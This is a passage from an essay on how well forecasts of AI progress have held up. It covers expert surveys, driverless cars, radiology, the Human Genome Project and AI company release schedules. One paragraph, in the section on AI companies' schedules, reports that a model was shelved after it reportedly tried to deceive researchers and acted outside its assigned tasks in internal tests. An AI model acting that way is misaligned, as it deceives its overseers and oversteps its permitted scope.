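| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | 2061 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | 2060 |
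| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, notes that forecasts had moved later since 2016. AI Impacts used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. That cannot fully explain the shift, because Walsh used a definition close to Müller and Bostrom's and still got 2061. The later surveys reached more mainstream researchers, and the median among the most cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed was already 2050, so perhaps half of the apparent shift came from asking different people.

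The forecast date in the AI Impacts surveys moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, although this period included AlphaGo and the first large language models. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether the larger 2023 sample explained the jump. They found that 2023 respondents from the two conferences covered in 2022 gave much the same answers as the other respondents.

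Forecasts barely moved for six years, which looks like anchoring, but the sudden jump does not, because anchored forecasters should adjust little by little. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their view of any one task. On the 32 milestones in both surveys, dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven moved later.

By spring 2026, the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for artificial general intelligence, defined by performance at non-physical work and by cost, was 2050. That date is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely, and would be several years later without that condition. It is not directly comparable with the 2023 survey's date of 2047, but it does not suggest that experts' dates kept moving earlier as fast as they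 had in 2023.

The panel also asked the same people about AI's impact on society by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-point scale, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down. A change within that range can still be substantial, because one point separates a "technology of the decade" from a "technology of the century". Superforecasters moved up by 0.39 points on average, about twice as much as experts.

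### Anchoring without a winter

Researchers with short careers can anchor on the pace they have seen themselves. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it, and 10% said it had been faster in the first half. Respondents who expected this acceleration to continue should have given earlier dates than a straight-line extrapolation of progress over their own careers. But according to AI Impacts, the extrapolation and the respondents' direct answers both gave a median of 40 years from 2016. In 2023, Sandkühler and colleagues got 19 years from the extrapolation and 24 from the direct question.

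This is the best sign of anchoring in the surveys, and it resembles the habit that Shannon had described by 1963, before either winter. But it is not conclusive, because the direct question required machines to do every task better than people, and the hardest tasks may take much longer than the typical subfield. Researchers could have allowed for both the acceleration and these hardest tasks, and still matched the straight line by coincidence.

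Todd often forecast halfway between the slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. The AI winters cannot explain this, because the slower trend that lowered his forecasts was only a few years old and was itself rapid by historical standards. Forecasters can therefore anchor on a recent period of fast progress as well as on a winter.

Splitting the difference may not have been a mistake. Someone who thinks two trends are equally likely can reasonably choose a figure between them, even though it will be wrong whichever one continues. It becomes anchoring when the forecaster keeps doing it after the evidence shows which trend is continuing. Todd's case looks more like learning, though a little slow, than anchoring. He says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected this and his habit of underestimating progress on a logarithmic scale, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

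Kokotajlo and colleagues revised their forecasts in a similar way in April 2026. They had estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. When new models stayed on the faster trend, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Over two years, doubling every 5.5 months gives about 21-fold growth, while doubling every 4 months gives 64-fold growth. Even these forecasters, who already expected AI to transform the world within a few years, had started from too slow a trend. They had also told readers to expect revisions in both directions, as people learning from evidence would.

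A late date for human-level AI doesn't prove anchoring either. If people gave late dates because they expected the slow pace of the past to continue, they should also have underestimated near-term progress. Epoch AI compared respondents to the AI Digest's survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The group with later dates forecast 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some in that group may have expected the same benchmark scores as the others but a longer wait between good scores and machines that could do everything. Most respondents followed AI news closely, so the result may not hold for veteran researchers or the public.

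Superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent progress the most, and few of them can have worked in AI during a winter. AI experts, the group most likely to include people who had, came closer. Personal memories of the winters therefore cannot be the main cause of the recent errors. They better explain the shortage of dated forecasts after 1973 and the views of a few individuals, such as Schank and Hanson, who said what they had learned from being wrong.

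People can also learn about the winters second-hand. The familiar argument that AI has been overhyped before may have made some superforecasters more cautious, but the surveys included no questions about what respondents knew of the winters, so we can't use them to estimate how many.

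## Capabilities that came late and projects that finished early

Driverless cars gave forecasters a more recent reason for caution than the AI winters. Dozens of companies worked on them, computers became faster every year, and neural networks made cars better at recognising what was on the road. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that companies and their investors spent about $100 billion over a decade. Driverless cars still came later than most people had forecast, so rival teams, growing compute and new methods are not enough to make a capability arrive early.

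### Forecasts of driverless cars

On 25 September 2012, California's governor visited Google to sign a law allowing tests of driverless cars on public roads. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would experience the technology, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). Three years later, reporters asked Chris Urmson, who ran the project, when people could buy such a car. Urmson hoped his 12-year-old son would never need a driving licence, which implied a wait of about four years. Fortune (2015) reported that most car executives expected to wait a decade or more.

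Other forecasters were also hopeful. In University of Michigan-Dearborn's *The road ahead* (2014), more than half of an expert panel expected cars with fail-safe automated freeway driving to be on sale by 2020. According to *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021), the US transport secretary, Anthony Foxx, said in 2016 that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021.

How late the cars were depends on what counts as arrival. The first services came from Waymo, the company that Google's project became.

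| What counts as arrival | When it happened |
|---|---|
| A taxi with no driver, open to the public in a limited area | October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
| The same service across a major city | June 2024, in San Francisco |
| Service in at least ten US cities | 2026 |
| A customer's own car that can drive itself anywhere | Not yet |

By the first definition, the event came about three years after the latest date consistent with Brin's remark. But at the same ceremony he predicted that driverless cars would be commercially available within a decade. The Phoenix taxis met that forecast two years early, unless he meant cars that people could buy. The cars Urmson and Foxx had in mind have still not arrived.

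Many of the most famous forecasts were project schedules. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that senior executives made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he reports that 18 were due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true. Ford had promised a self-driving car for 2021, but in 2019 its chief executive admitted that "we overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?*. These are late projects of the kind the planning studies describe.

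That explanation does not apply to the Michigan panel or Foxx, who were not scheduling their own work. They may have taken their dates from the companies, but the capability still came later than they forecast.

Opinion then became more pessimistic. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) finds that studies from before 2019 were more optimistic than recent ones. Uber gave up developing driverless cars in 2020 and Lyft in 2021. *Why the dream of truly driverless cars is slowly dying* (The Next Web, June 2021) reported that many experts thought fully driverless cars were at least a decade away, and that some thought they might never come. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, January 2024) described sceptics as vindicated because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in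 June 2024.

Brooks predicted in January 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He now accepts that Waymo offers something that "looks and feels like this", eight years before that date. He does not count his prediction as a miss, because people help the cars remotely. If that objection is set aside, the service arrived later than executives expected in 2017 but earlier than Brooks, one of their best-known critics, predicted.

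### The position in late 2026

Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026) reports that Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and operated in 15 US cities by the end of October. In February, Waymo planned to enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, so it will probably miss that target. It has been opening the service in stages, and announced on 14 October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride (*From the road*, 2026).

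Tesla is well behind Waymo, whose cars drive about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla has moved its date for unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In December, Elon Musk said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work worldwide in 2027, although its release would depend on regulators (trend.at, 2026, *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können*).

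The effect on jobs is even further behind. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that self-driving technology might replace millions of driving jobs over the coming decade. With a few months of that decade left, it has replaced nowhere near that many.

### Whether safe driving is a conjunctive target

Driverless cars may still fit the main argument, because a safe public service required several conditions to be met together. The cars had to handle rare situations, the sensors had to be good enough, regulators had to agree and somebody had to pay.

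The evidence supports this better for widespread service than for the first service. Cost did not stop Waymo from starting. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, but Waymo kept expanding. Permission is not always what holds it back either. In August the Californian regulator approved service across 18 counties, but Waymo said it would move into them gradually. Cost may matter more for how far the service spreads. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no rider aboard.

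Rare situations are a better explanation for the long wait. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter. If they had made one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, they would have made more than 3,000 in those three months. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would score almost perfectly on most benchmarks, but the same failure rate per mile would be far too high for a taxi company. In 2019 Jaguar Land Rover's head of engineering told Autocar that carmakers could get 80% of the way very quickly, but that once the car was in charge, "the only answer is zero accidents".

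Rare situations can also affect a whole fleet at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. The cars could treat the unlit signals as stop signs, but some first sent a request for a person to confirm. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, and did not resume until the end of July.

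Remote help made the target easier, because a car that can get help from a person does not have to handle every situation itself. This may be why the service came much sooner than Brooks expected. Brooks reports a belief that the cars need help every few miles, but California's figures show 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the quarter, or about one every 200 miles. The state may not count every kind of help.

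### Whether this rescues the argument unfairly

The main argument predicts nothing if we can call every late arrival conjunctive and every early one disjunctive after the fact. Almost any event divides into conditions, and a forecaster who lists enough of them can make it look nearly impossible. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gets its figure this way, by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps.

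A fairer version needs a test that people can apply before they know the outcome. One possible test is whether a single success among many failures would be enough. It would be for a mathematician, who can discard a thousand bad proofs and keep the good one, especially if a computer can check it, but not for a taxi company, which can't discard the rides that ended in a crash.

This test correctly places proofs, competition problems and short programs among the early capabilities. It also correctly places telephone banking and booking flights among the late ones, because customers will not accept an assistant that sometimes sends money to the wrong account. It fails for folding laundry and Angry Birds, which were also overdue even though mistakes there do little harm and a machine can try again. Chess does not fit well either, since it required only one victory, which came thirty years late.

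The test was also chosen after the answers were known, so its successes are weak evidence until someone uses it on new forecasts. Brooks came closest to making the point in advance. In 2018 he distinguished the speed of research from the speed of large-scale deployment and gave separate dates for limited and unrestricted taxi services. But he was too cautious about Waymo, at least on a lenient reading.

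Accepting the test also weakens the main argument. Much of the work that people would like AI to do unsupervised, such as running a company's accounts or treating patients, is more like driving than proving theorems. For that work, a fast rise in benchmark scores is weaker evidence of when anyone will rely on the system.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, but added that it might take ten.

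This was a fairly good forecast about reading particular kinds of image. In 2017 a team at Stanford reported a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers than the usual method and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%. Radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial shows what radiologists and AI can do together.

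Hinton's statement was wrong as advice about the job. American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, about 1,200. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for unusual scans, and a program that finds pneumonia does none of these other tasks. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. The two halves of his statement needed separate dates, because a hospital can use a program for years without employing fewer people.

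### The Human Genome Project

Some projects are exceptions to the usual pattern and finish early. The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read the sequence of human DNA, began in October 1990 with a plan to finish in 15 years for about $3 billion.

| Milestone | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| Finished sequence, under the plan of 1990 | 2005 | April 2003 |
| Finished sequence, under the plan of October 1998 | End of 2003 | April 2003 |
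| Working draft, under the plan of October 1998 | End of 2001 | June 2000 |
| The regions that the plan left out | None | 2022, and 2023 for the Y chromosome |

The project therefore finished about two and a half years early and slightly under budget. The finished sequence covered about 99% of the part of the genome that contains genes, exceeding the target of 95%.

The target helped the project finish early because it left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read reliably. If the goal had been to read every base (letter) of the sequence, the project would have finished at least 17 years late. A taxi company can only partly leave out the hardest cases, by choosing which streets and weather to drive in.

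Cheaper sequencing mattered most. At the start, a finished base cost about $10, so reading three billion of them would have cost $30 billion. The planners set a goal of 50 cents a base, a twentyfold drop that would have cut the total to $1.5 billion. By the end, a base cost less than 10 cents, a drop of at least a hundredfold.

Progress was very uneven as a result. After eight of the 15 years, the project had finished less than a tenth of the sequence. Someone who assumed progress would continue at that rate, as Hanson did for AI, would have expected the rest to take more than seventy years. The slow start didn't mean the project was failing, because part of the early years had gone into maps and better methods.

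Competition was part of the reason the timetable changed. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. Within days, the Wellcome Trust, which paid for much of the British work, sharply increased its funding. Five months later, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003. It then brought the draft forward again, and the two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

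It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran two of the largest public sequencing centres, had already proposed in the mid-1990s to have most of the sequence by about 2001. Competition and cheaper sequencing were also connected, because Celera's parent company made the new sequencing machines and sold them to both sides. Without those machines, extra urgency would have achieved much less. Celera probably affected the date of the draft more than the date of the finished sequence.

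The genome project shared two features with the capabilities that arrived early. Its most important input was improving quickly, and researchers could divide the work among many laboratories doing much the same thing. The solar farms in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, which were rarely late, also had the second feature. In the main argument, capabilities benefit from growth outside any one team, but a project can benefit from it too if its plan allows for better tools.

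### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation project also had a fixed term, but it was committed to one method. Muehlhauser notes that Japan announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and that the United States responded by forming its own research consortium. The Japanese trade ministry spent about $400 million on the project between 1982 and 1992.

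The project's early plans included machines that could understand speech and translate between languages with 90% accuracy and a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The method was logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The project designed special computers to do this on many processors at once, and aimed for at least 100 million logical steps a second.

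The engineers built such computers, the largest with 512 processors, and roughly reached the lower end of the speed target. A theorem-proving program running on one of them settled some open questions in algebra. But the project did not produce useful translation or conversation, and few companies wanted the machines. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that special hardware for logic offered little advantage. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

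The project finished close to on time but failed to meet its original aims. Datasets of late projects can omit such cases, because a sponsor with a fixed budget may reduce the goals and keep the date.

Good machine translation and speech recognition came more than twenty years after the project's deadline, from programs that learn from large collections of text and sound. This supports premise 4, since the planners had not chosen the approach that worked. But the long delay fits poorly with any stronger claim that new methods make capabilities arrive early.

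### AI companies' schedules

AI companies offer a closer comparison, because their projects run at the same time as the field's progress. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, reportedly expected the successor to GPT-4 around the middle of 2024, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. During that delay, OpenAI's reasoning models set a new record on FrontierMath, and one of its models reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, a result few forecasters had expected so soon. OpenAI therefore had a late project and an early capability in the same year, partly because the capability came from a different line of work than the delayed project.

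OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, added two more models later that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and done things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

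A schedule slips when work takes longer than expected. Here the model existed, and the company decided not to sell it, so counting that decision as another example of the planning fallacy would exaggerate the evidence for the fallacy. One could argue that the work was unfinished and the October date allowed too little time for it, since OpenAI had presumably set out partly to build a model that stays within its instructions. Outsiders cannot tell how much time the schedule included for fixing such problems.

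The field as a whole kept advancing. OpenAI announced its large set of mathematical results on 6 October, the month it had planned to release the cancelled model, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. But the decision matters for forecasts of events that depend on public release. If companies hold back more models for safety reasons, those events will come later even when the capabilities are not delayed.

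Data centres, like other construction projects, sometimes finish late and sometimes early. In November 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because a developer was late finishing a data centre. In May 2024 Musk reportedly told investors that his AI company, xAI, would have a large new supercomputer running by autumn 2025, but its first 100,000 chips were already running in September 2024. The company saved time by using an empty factory and generating some of its own power. Neither site had much effect on the world's total computing power.

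### Surprises that people remember

A rival explanation for the whole contrast is that people remember early surprises and forget quiet delays. Newspapers report it when a program wins a medal, but they have no event to report when another year passes without a robot that can help an elderly person wash.

Brooks wrote his list in January 2018, so it records some of these non-events. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he finds no plausible demonstration of a robot that carries parcels from a van into a house, and no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one task in the physical care of the elderly. Special freeway lanes for driverless cars have not appeared, and neither have the garages where cars were supposed to park themselves. Brooks chose many of these items because he thought other people were too excited about them, so the list probably contains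 more late arrivals than a neutral one would.

People also abandon forecasts before they fail. *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically* reports 15 surveys of 18,970 members of the public between 2014 and 2019. In the surveys from 2014 to 2016, 15–22% of respondents expected most cars in their country to drive themselves by 2020, but in later surveys only 3–5% did. Someone who compared only the final survey with the outcome would hardly notice that the earlier forecasts had been wrong.

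If selective memory is the whole explanation, early arrivals should stop outnumbering late ones once somebody writes the full list in advance and scores every item. The main argument does not predict this. Early arrivals did not outnumber late ones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers when Alexander scored it in 2023, but they did in the AI questions in the 2022 tournament and in the mathematics forecasts made since. Selective memory cannot explain the errors in these later forecasts, because they were in writing.

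The choice of questions may still introduce some selection bias. Researchers write benchmarks for tasks that computers can attempt and that are easy to score, and far more of these exist for mathematics than for housework. A tournament with as many questions about laundry as about examinations might have produced a more even record. Selective memory can also bias impressions the other way, because two of the best-remembered predictions in the field, the 1957 chess forecast and the 2010s forecasts of driverless cars, are famous for being too early.

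### Amara's law

Another explanation is Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, who ran the Institute for the Future in California. He said that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. On this view, the error depends on how far ahead people are forecasting, not on whether the forecast concerns one team or a whole field.

Straight-line thinking can produce this pattern. Suppose a technology starts at 1 unit and doubles every two years, while enthusiasts expect it to gain 2 units a year. After four years they expect 9 units and get 4. The two are about equal after eight years, and after twelve the enthusiasts expect 25 and get 64. Hype about the starting speed explains why they expect too much at first, and Shannon's remark about straight lines explains why they expect too little later.

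If the law held for AI capabilities, near dates should pass with nothing to show for them and distant ones should prove too cautious. The cases so far fit only in part:

| Forecast | Years ahead | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters on the MATH benchmark, 2021 | 1 | Early |
| LEAP experts on LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026 | 1 | Early |
| Executives on driverless cars, 2017 | Up to 8 | Late |
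| Simon on computer chess, 1957 | 10 | Late |
| Human Genome Project, 1990 | 15 | Early |
| AI researchers on publishable theorems, 2016 | 50 | Early |

The last four rows fit the law if ten years counts as the short run, but the first two do not. Amara did not say how many years the short run lasts, so the law is hard to test.

The long-range successes are also less impressive than they look, because a forecast made in 2016 for 2066 can be proved too cautious at any time before 2066 but can't be proved too hopeful until then. Old forecasts avoid this problem because their dates have passed. The Fifth Generation's planners and I. J. Good both made forecasts ten years or more ahead, and both were much too hopeful.

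A cleaner test compares the same people's forecasts of the same quantity for a near date and a distant one. LEAP's experts forecast LiveCodeBench Pro scores for 2026 and 2030, and within weeks a model reached the score they had forecast for 2030, though on a small sample. They had underestimated the 2026 score as well as the 2030 one, whereas Amara's law predicts overestimation in the short run.

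Amara was talking about a technology's effects, however, and the law describes those better. Driverless cars disappointed people for most of a decade, then spread to 15 cities after many of the same people had stopped expecting them. For such cases the law offers a reason, missing from the main argument, for the direction of the error to reverse over time. It does not predict when the reversal will come. Anyone who applied it to driverless cars in 2021 would have needed to know whether nine years after Brin's speech was still the short run.
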